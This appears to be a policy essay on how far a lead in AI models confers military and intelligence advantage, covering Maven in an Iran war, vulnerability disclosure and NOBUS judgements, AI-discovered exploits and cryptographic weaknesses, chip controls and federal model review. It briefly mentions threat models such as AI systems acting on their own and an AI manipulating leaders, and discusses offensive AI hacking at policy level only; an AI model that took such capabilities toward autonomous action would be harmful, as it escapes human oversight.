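The American lead in AI models probably gave the United States little advantage in the first weeks of the war. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released three months before the war, scored higher than any version of Claude that engineers could have put into Maven in late 2024. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so Iran could have downloaded them. Palantir may have installed newer versions of Claude before the war, which would weaken the comparison. Either way, a model would not have given Iran American satellites, Tomahawk missiles, control of the air or decades of files on enemy bases.

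American forces could also have hit many of the same targets without Claude, because Maven already had computer vision and the targets were already on lists. They might have planned more slowly, and the Washington Post's sources thought the added speed mattered. But nobody has published a comparison of Maven with and without Claude, or of two versions of Claude, so the frontier model's contribution is unknown.

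That contribution may grow. Albergotti reported that Palantir expects language models to take over more of the planning, including suggesting strategies. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, already describes the American lead in frontier models as an advantage "on which the military relies". The Iran campaign is weak evidence for that view. The evidence would be stronger if officers were using models for decisions in which a model six months more advanced clearly changed the result.

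### Does adopting AI matter more than inventing it?

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued for adoption-capacity theory, the idea that countries gain from a military innovation only if they can afford it and reorganise their forces to use it. When an innovation demands a lot of reorganisation, the inventor's head start may be worth little. Britain, for example, pioneered aircraft carriers during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make them the centre of a fleet. To do that, they had to train pilots, change how admirals fought and put less faith in battleships.

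Horowitz applied the same reasoning to AI. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budget rules slowed the government in adopting them. He thought China might get there later "but adopt the upside faster". He also rejected the search for an AI equivalent of the stealth bomber, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a particular weapon.

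Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, made a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries than by monopolizing the most advanced products. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. By 1914, the United States had become the leading industrial power. For AI, this would mean that having ordinary engineers who can use a good model matters more than having the best model a few months before rivals do.

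Microsoft data from January 2026 ranked the United States 24th in the share of working-age people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, according to The Scaffold's *24th place*. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%. These figures are a poor guide to military strength, since a small country can have a high rate of use without a large army or many factories. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) examined military procurement and concluded that America's problem in military AI is institutional rather than technological. Ruzic argued that rivals with fewer resources have had to make choices that produce deadlier weapons.

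The Iran war supports Horowitz's theory in two ways. American forces benefited from AI after spending years building Maven into their command system. They also adopted the tools that speed up targeting without reorganising the rest of the process. If staff cuts did keep civilian-harm specialists from assessing Minab, the Pentagon had removed people whose work becomes more important as a target list grows. A mandate to adopt Maven measures how many units use it, which would not reveal this kind of failure.

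The theory best explains why a small lead in a widely available technology fades or fails to matter. It is less useful when an invention works almost immediately and needs little reorganisation.

### Wonder weapons

In early 2025, RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five hard problems that artificial general intelligence could create for national security. The first was the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave the Senate the example of a system so good at breaking into computers that one surprise attack could leave an enemy unable to retaliate in kind. He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. A cyber weapon of this kind could spread through existing networks, so no factory would have to build it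 first.

But Mitre did not predict a wonder weapon, and in the same testimony cited Horowitz's finding that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. The other four problems were a broader shift in power between states, help for non-experts who want to build weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability from the race itself.

Since then, models have become much better at hacking, which is the closest so far to Mitre's example, but no state is known to have used a model to disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Maven does not fit the description either, because it makes familiar weapons quicker to use and Iran was able to keep fighting.

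### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead of even months could be decisive once AI begins to improve itself. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. He thought superintelligent researchers could fit decades of weapons development into a few years, and might even find a way to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them.

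The strength of this argument is that it does not assume today's models are decisive. If AI made weapons research ten times as fast in both countries, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. But by the formula for a lead in the field, the leader would still gain nothing from it if its military took six months longer than the rival's to build and deploy new weapons. If it took a year longer, the rival would have each generation of weapons first. The lead's military value therefore depends on whether AI can speed up factories, testing and training as much as it speeds up research.

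Amodei made a similar claim about China in September 2026, writing that a Chinese lead in AI could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objected that somebody still has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories and get the drones to the battlefield. The need for manufacturing may make a Chinese lead more worrying than an American one. China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could probably turn a good drone-piloting model into a large fleet sooner than the United States could.

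James Fearon makes the most detailed case that a lead in AI would not be decisive in war, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that no advantage in AI would make it safe to invade a country that can destroy some of the invader's cities. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to find and disable nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could keep its command systems off outside networks, use decoys or choose its moves at random. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon also argues that turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a working weapon takes factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree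 with one another.

Fearon's argument may not apply to limited wars. Nuclear weapons deter invasion and threats to a state's survival, but they may not prevent defeat in, for example, a naval battle over Taiwan. A better model could help a country win such a battle if it found ships faster or guided drones through jamming. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller worries.

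The events of 2026 have strengthened one part of Aschenbrenner's case, because AI now does much of the work of building better AI. They have not tested his further claim that this would lead to military dominance. Iran was a much easier opponent than China because it had no nuclear weapons and no comparable AI, yet American forces had not defeated it after nearly nine months. That counts against the idea that current models win wars, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligent weapons laboratory could do.

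## What happens when AI finds flaws in networks and codes?

A country can use a lead in AI sooner in cyber operations than in almost any other area. A better drone-piloting model needs a fleet of drones, but an agency with access to a model that finds software flaws can use it immediately against existing networks. However, rivals often run the same software, so a flaw that lets the NSA into a ministry in Beijing may also let Chinese spies into an American power company. The NSA therefore has to decide what to do about each flaw it learns of.

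### Report a flaw or keep it?

If the agency tells the software's maker, the company can write a repair, called a patch. Everyone who installs the patch is safer, including the people the agency wanted to spy on. If the agency stays silent, it can keep using the flaw, but Americans remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, set up around 2010, to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. ("Equities" are agencies' interests in a flaw.) Under rules the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other members, which have five working days to claim an interest. Ten departments and offices take part, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. Their representatives consider how many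 people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely a rival is to find the flaw and what intelligence it could yield. They vote if they cannot agree. The software's maker should normally hear within seven working days of a decision to disclose. The representatives must reconsider each year any decision to keep a flaw secret.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this review process works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how serious the other 9% were or how long it had used any of the flaws before disclosing them. The first official count to become public was 39 disclosures in the 2023 financial year, including ten flaws the government had earlier chosen to keep secret. The government did not reveal how many flaws it was still keeping secret. The rules also allow a company that tells the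 government about a flaw to limit what officials do with the information, for instance through a confidentiality agreement. That exception will matter more as AI developers find more of the flaws.

Officials find secrecy easiest to defend when they believe that only their own side could exploit a flaw. They call such a flaw NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2013 that if exploiting a weakness in encryption took "four acres of Cray computers", for example, the agency would not feel obliged to have it repaired. A NOBUS judgement is a forecast of what other people can do, and it can fail because a rival finds the flaw independently or because someone steals it.

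The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years. The tool was stolen, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread abroad and did roughly $10 billion of damage.

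Microsoft's patch had been available for almost two months when WannaCry struck, but many organisations had not installed it. A flaw can therefore remain dangerous long after the software's maker has fixed it, and an agency that waits for signs of theft before warning anyone has probably waited too long.

### How long will a flaw stay exclusive?

Before AI could do this work, a flaw often stayed secret for years. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found only about 6% of them within a year, and that the average flaw lasted nearly seven years. Other researchers put the rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20% a year. Even at that rate, an agency had a good chance of keeping a flaw secret for some time.

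A lead in AI makes more flaws look like ones that only the leading country can exploit. If an American model finds a flaw that human experts have missed for a decade, and the best Chinese model cannot find it, it seems reasonable to judge the flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us"). The July tests, in which Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best American models at attacking a browser, would encourage that judgement.

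But the same lead also means that the judgement holds for less time. If one model can find a flaw, any other model of similar ability probably can too, and rivals expect to build such a model within months. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind the American frontier in cyber tasks. Once a Chinese developer catches up, it can search the same software for thousands of flaws at once, so an agency could lose much of its collection in a few weeks.

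A simple rule shows what this does to secrecy. It is an illustration, not an official formula. Suppose that a rival will find a flaw in *T* months and that repair takes *R* months from the day the agency reports it, including the time people take to install the patch. Then:

longest safe secrecy = *T* − *R*

If *T* is 6 and *R* is 4, the agency can keep the flaw secret for two months, but then has to report it so that the repair is complete by the time the rival finds the flaw. If it waits five months, the repair finishes in month nine and its own country is exposed for three months. If the rival needs only four months, the agency cannot safely keep the flaw secret at all.

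Encryption is a much harder case, because governments and companies take years to replace it. In June 2026 Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to adopt post-quantum encryption, which engineers designed to withstand future quantum computers. For the most important systems the deadlines are 2030 and 2031, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported. Measured from December 2026, even the 2030 deadline gives an *R* of about 48 months:

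| Case | *T* | *R* | Longest safe secrecy | Exposure if the agency reports at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 6 | 4 | 2 months | None |
| Software flaw, faster rival | 4 | 4 | None | None |
| Flaw in encryption | 6 | 48 | None | 42 months |

When an agency learns of a flaw in an encryption method, it is already too late to protect messages sent earlier. A rival that has recorded the encrypted traffic can read it whenever it learns how, even if the flaw has since been repaired. Each month that the agency keeps the flaw secret may expose another month of messages.

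The rule depends on the estimate of *T*, and an average can mislead. Suppose *T* is equally likely to be 2 or 10 months. Under the rule, the average of 6 months means two months of secrecy, but if *T* is actually 2, that delay doubles the exposure from two months to four. Theft can reduce *T* to almost nothing, as it did with EternalBlue. Each use of a flaw also gives the victim a chance to notice it.

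Reporting a flaw can shorten *T* as well. Attackers study new patches to find the flaws they repair, and AI makes this faster. That is a reason to tell the people who can fix a flaw before anyone else, but not to keep the flaw secret. AI can also shorten *R* by writing patches, though someone still has to install them in hospitals and power stations.

The rule covers only the safety of a country's own systems. An agency might leave those systems somewhat exposed to gain access to a very valuable target, and if only the rival uses the software, keeping the flaw secret adds little risk at home. The equities process exists to weigh these trade-offs. Its members designed it for flaws that skilled people found one at a time, and they will struggle to give the same attention to hundreds a week.

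### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model had found and exploited flaws, without human help, in "almost every piece of software" that researchers tried. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In terms of the rule, a restricted release lets repairs start while *T* is still long. AI companies and other firms made the same case in an open letter in August. They called for using "the defenders' window" and predicted that AI-driven attacks would become more frequent and more complicated within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

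The NSA was among the early testers of Anthropic's Mythos model and reportedly used it to find several flaws in its own systems. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) said the result had alarmed people in the security industry, because the agency's defences are supposed to be among the best anywhere. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's networks would be far harder without Mythos, and the agency kept using it despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic products.

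The NSA was also interested in using Mythos for attack. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* cites current and former officials who said the agency was running critical tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. Two months earlier, Ferreira had relayed a report that the agency was already using Mythos in offensive operations. Both accounts could be true if the NSA started with easier targets. Nobody seems to have named a foreign network that the agency broke into with Mythos, so the model's value for spying is hard for outsiders to judge.

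A recently departed senior official overstated the stakes in saying that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The NSA broke into foreign networks for decades before it had the model, and China got into American communications, water and power systems without anything comparable, in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The agency stood to lose a new advantage that it expected to be temporary. Officials feared that China might be months away from a similar model, and an advantage that may soon end creates pressure to use it quickly.

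Defence and attack also interfere with each other. When a member of Project Glasswing repairs software used worldwide, the NSA's foreign targets get the repair too, and the agency may lose a flaw that it would have found with the same model. It loses less where a target runs local software that few Americans use, and it can keep flaws in that software secret with little danger at home. A private company's choice of partners can therefore determine what happens to a flaw before any official has submitted it to the equities process.

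In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Finding a flaw means noticing that code is unsafe, while exploiting it means building a working attack, which can take an expert weeks. CAISI's scores are consistent with the jump in exploitation, since Mythos Preview came well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks on browser flaws.

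A model that is good at exploiting flaws helps an attacker even when the flaws are publicly known. Many victims of WannaCry had failed to install a patch, and a model that quickly turns a newly announced flaw into a working attack gives such people less time to install one. It also helps a defender decide which reported flaws to repair first. If the trend holds, the advantage lasts about seven months before ordinary progress produces the same ability elsewhere. A flaw that takes four months to repair can therefore be kept secret for at most three months if it is to be fixed before others have that ability.

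### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Programmers can patch a mistake in encryption software as they would any other bug, but if the mathematics itself is weak, engineers have to replace the method in every browser, bank server and satellite that uses it.

By the time it launched, Mythos Preview had found programming mistakes in several major encryption libraries. In July Anthropic reported that the model had also found mathematical weaknesses. It significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both with little risk.

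Two later sets of discoveries became public within days of each other, and many people confused them:

| | Lattice findings | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Two new post-quantum standards, in theory | Some encryption in use today |
| What is public | The papers, since 30 November | Only that the findings exist |
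| Practical danger | None at present | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

The lattice findings are named for the mathematics behind the new standards. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that Anthropic's attack would need a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers found the attack would take far more computing power against the current standards than older attacks that are already impractical.

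The withheld findings caused the alarm. On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised owners of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. It also warned that encryption is built so deeply into some equipment that owners may have to replace the hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that these systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

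Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". The NSA and two other federal bodies said at the same time that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Security experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

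Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave a little more detail in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had "always existed", but did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several years.

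That is an *R* of about seven months. If a rival needed six months to find the same weaknesses, the companies would be exposed for roughly one month, compared with 42 months for a federal agency that waited until the end of 2030. Most organisations have neither the money nor the engineers to move that fast. Google, which has both, set itself a target of 2029 as recently as March.

Nobody has officially named the affected methods or explained how badly the discoveries weaken them. Several of the guesses that Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* pointed to elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one common version was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for any attack that takes less effort than expected, even one too slow to use. The NSA's guidance tells operators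 to remove some widely used methods, but Matishak and Martin noted that it does not describe those methods as broken and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. The public evidence does not settle whether the guesses are right.

Even NIST, the civilian standards agency, added little. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would publish a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Soghoian pointed out that the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the withheld findings.

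Announcing the danger while withholding the method is a sensible compromise when repair takes years. Publishing the method would have given every rival the attack long before most owners could replace their encryption, and saying nothing would have left owners with no reason to hurry. But the compromise has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and Soghoian feared that a rushed and badly planned replacement could take down important systems. Rivals also learned from the announcement that there was something to find, much as Flerov did in 1942 from the silence of American physicists.

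### Did anyone try to exploit the findings first?

There is no public evidence that the NSA or any other agency has used the withheld findings to read encrypted messages, or that it delayed a warning so that it could. But such an operation would be highly classified, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that discussions between the administration and the companies had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This comes close to Hayden's example of NOBUS. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so an attack that needs enormous numbers of them might look exclusive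 for longer than one that needs only a clever model. But methods tend to become cheaper, and China can rent chips abroad.

VandeHei reported that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. He was unsure whether all of them had stopped. A day later, Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) cited a Reuters report that all three had. The same report described possible rules that would require researchers to have security clearances and let the NSA see their findings first. The NSA was also considering limiting commercial customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The story relied on two unnamed people, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

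The NSA disputed the suggestion that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

A first look would be as useful for spying as for defence, where it would let the agency warn the owners of vulnerable systems before a paper came out. The reports do not show which purpose officials had in mind, and an agency with both jobs may not have to choose in advance. The equities process should be the safeguard, but neither the NSA's press release nor the companies' joint statement mentions it.

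The NSA's public warning is the best evidence against a plan to hoard the findings, because telling the world to abandon older encryption will eventually make foreign messages harder to read. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also reported that two companies had made the same discovery independently, so officials could hardly assume that nobody else would. The warning does not rule out spying, though, because foreign governments will need years to upgrade too. The NSA could urge repairs at home while it reads the traffic of those that move slowly.

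Whether a pause in the research would make Americans safer depends on how a rival is most likely to learn the method. If the quickest way for China to get it is to steal it from an American company, a pause leaves less to steal and lengthens *T*. But if Chinese researchers are developing it themselves, a pause does not slow them, and it deprives Americans of early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI took the second view, saying that "American labs are not the only research labs". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that other companies and independent experts agreed that controls would damage national security. The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but their argument follows from the long repair time, because owners who need years to replace their encryption benefit from every month of notice.

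Knowing when the weaknesses were discovered would help show how the government used its time. If officials learned of them in July and began briefing the owners of vulnerable systems in August, defence was probably the priority. A gap of several months would make that less likely. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not publish the exact timeline for security reasons, and the government has not published one either.

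## How has Washington tried to widen the lead?

Since 2022 the US government has tried to widen its lead over China by restricting China's access to chips. Since 2025 it has also dropped rules on American developers and ordered the military to adopt their models faster. Chip controls can widen the lead in deployed military AI by slowing China's model development, and faster adoption can widen it by getting American models to the US military sooner. But Washington has weakened its own chip controls by letting Nvidia sell better chips to China. In 2026, advanced hacking models and then a run of safety failures led the administration, which had promised few rules, to start reviewing models before release.

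### The Sullivan doctrine

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls. The United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

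The difference between the two aims grows with time. Suppose the best American chip doubles in speed every two years, and each doubling is a generation. If China may always buy chips that are two generations old, its best import is always a quarter as fast as the best American chip. If Washington instead fixes the limit at a quarter of today's top speed, China's best import will be an eighth as fast as the best American chip in two years and a sixteenth as fast in four. The gap then grows without any new decision by Washington, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

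Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that controls could do more than preserve a lead. He said sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. China is a harder target because it has a large chip industry and can pay to expand it.

The speech also covered spending at home, including $52 billion for the American chip industry. Sullivan also called the ability to attract the world's best scientists and engineers an advantage "that's ours to lose". In September 2025, Trump introduced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, which works against that part of the plan.

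### Chip controls and chip sales

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips without a licence. The rule measured a chip's processing performance:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

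The 2022 export rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processed. The rule blocked a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,832. Nvidia responded to the rule with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 but had a slower link to other chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to stay under the new limits.

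| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Blocked since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Blocked since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal at first, licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The Trump administration first tightened these controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20s sold in China. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers for a 25% cut. A January 2026 licensing rule limits a company's sales of such a chip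 to China to half of its American sales.

Officials who favour these sales argue that the exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. His argument resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. The argument is reasonable for a weak chip but much less so for the H200, given CFR's estimate that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers could train on those chips now and still switch to Huawei later.

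The controls generally apply to shipping a chip abroad but not to renting one in a data centre there. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it, saying it would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with friendly countries.

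Four years of controls have not visibly lengthened the US lead in AI models. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and most estimates for 2026 are close to that. The gap might have shrunk without the controls. Their effect on chips is clearer, since Huawei has struggled to buy the memory and machines it needs to compete with Nvidia.

### From testing to dominance

Biden also wanted the military to adopt AI quickly, but under detailed rules. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum on AI. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives its full title, which mentions American leadership, national security uses and "safety, security, and trustworthiness". The memorandum made the Commerce Department responsible for voluntary tests of frontier models before release. According to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect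 AI Misuse*, the tests were to check, among other things, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. An accompanying framework banned agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan argued that such rules would speed up adoption, because officials who do not know what is allowed tend to wait.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a separate Biden order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The order directed agencies to undo earlier measures that conflicted with this policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. Revoking Biden's order probably saved developers little time, because it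 had required them to report to the government but not to wait for its permission.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would help turn the American advantage in chips into more compute. It also proposed closing gaps in export controls on chipmaking equipment and exploring ways to check where exported chips end up. For the military, it recommended secure data centres and agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

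The plan also encouraged American developers to publish their models' weights so that companies around the world would build on American models rather than Chinese ones. Chinese developers can download those weights too. This does the United States little harm while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it would do more if the policy succeeded.

### Getting models into military use

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy addresses the time the military takes to adopt a model, which is the other part of the lead in the field. It ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", but the Pentagon did not estimate either danger or say how badly aligned a model would have to be before commanders should stop using it. Officials who follow the ranking would therefore favor speed in every case, including cases where a short delay would do little harm and a mistake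 could kill people.

Under a separate passage, headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

Hegseth also changed who has to justify a delay. An office that refuses a request for data from the Pentagon's AI chief must explain itself within seven days, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael defending this approach: "Speed defines victory in the AI era". But many of the Pentagon's safeguards, including its directive on autonomous weapons, are department policy rather than law, so such a board could waive them.

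The strategy's incentives also favor rapid adoption. Project leaders have to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and officials use figures on usage and "mission impact" to decide which projects keep their funding. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI risk losing funds. None of the measures the strategy names counts errors or civilian harm, though officials could define mission impact to include them.

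Individual services have followed the Pentagon's lead. The U.S. Navy has adopted its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and ordered agencies to make frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". They had until early October to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

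Other parts of the memorandum protect the lead in models. It told the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to help willing companies guard against distillation, vet their employees and secure their data centres. It also made foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection, which could give Washington a better estimate of its lead. It ordered agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or degrade a model that troops depend on, so that military systems would keep running in a crisis.

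Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. That is a fair account of its priorities, though the memorandum still requires testing and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. The timing is more of a problem, because agencies had the same 120 days to speed up purchasing and to draft standard methods for testing what they bought. War on the Rocks pointed out that a proposed AI testing range also depended on money from Congress.

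### The review of new models

Three days before that memorandum, Trump had signed an order that could delay new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traced the change of course to models that could find software flaws very quickly, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. In May CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation to beat China.

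Trump postponed signing an earlier draft of the voluntary vetting order in May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and that opposition to it had been attributed to Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI. OpenAI reportedly supported it. The final version allows up to 30 days. If developers waited the full period, a six-month lead would shrink by a sixth under the final version, compared with half under the earlier draft.

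Under the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review has several steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that agrees to take part gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
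4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get it next.

The order rules out compulsory licensing. It covers cyber capabilities only, with no mention of biological weapons or nuclear command systems.

A review like this delays a model's release but doesn't make the model less capable. It may help the United States use its lead, because the NSA can study each model before foreign governments or companies can buy it, and Chinese developers cannot distill a model that isn't yet on sale. During the review, the developer earns nothing from the model, and other users have to wait for it, including those who would have used it to repair their software.

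The administration finished the framework by 3 August and discussed it with AI companies the next day. The framework did not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later. OpenAI had already delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework.

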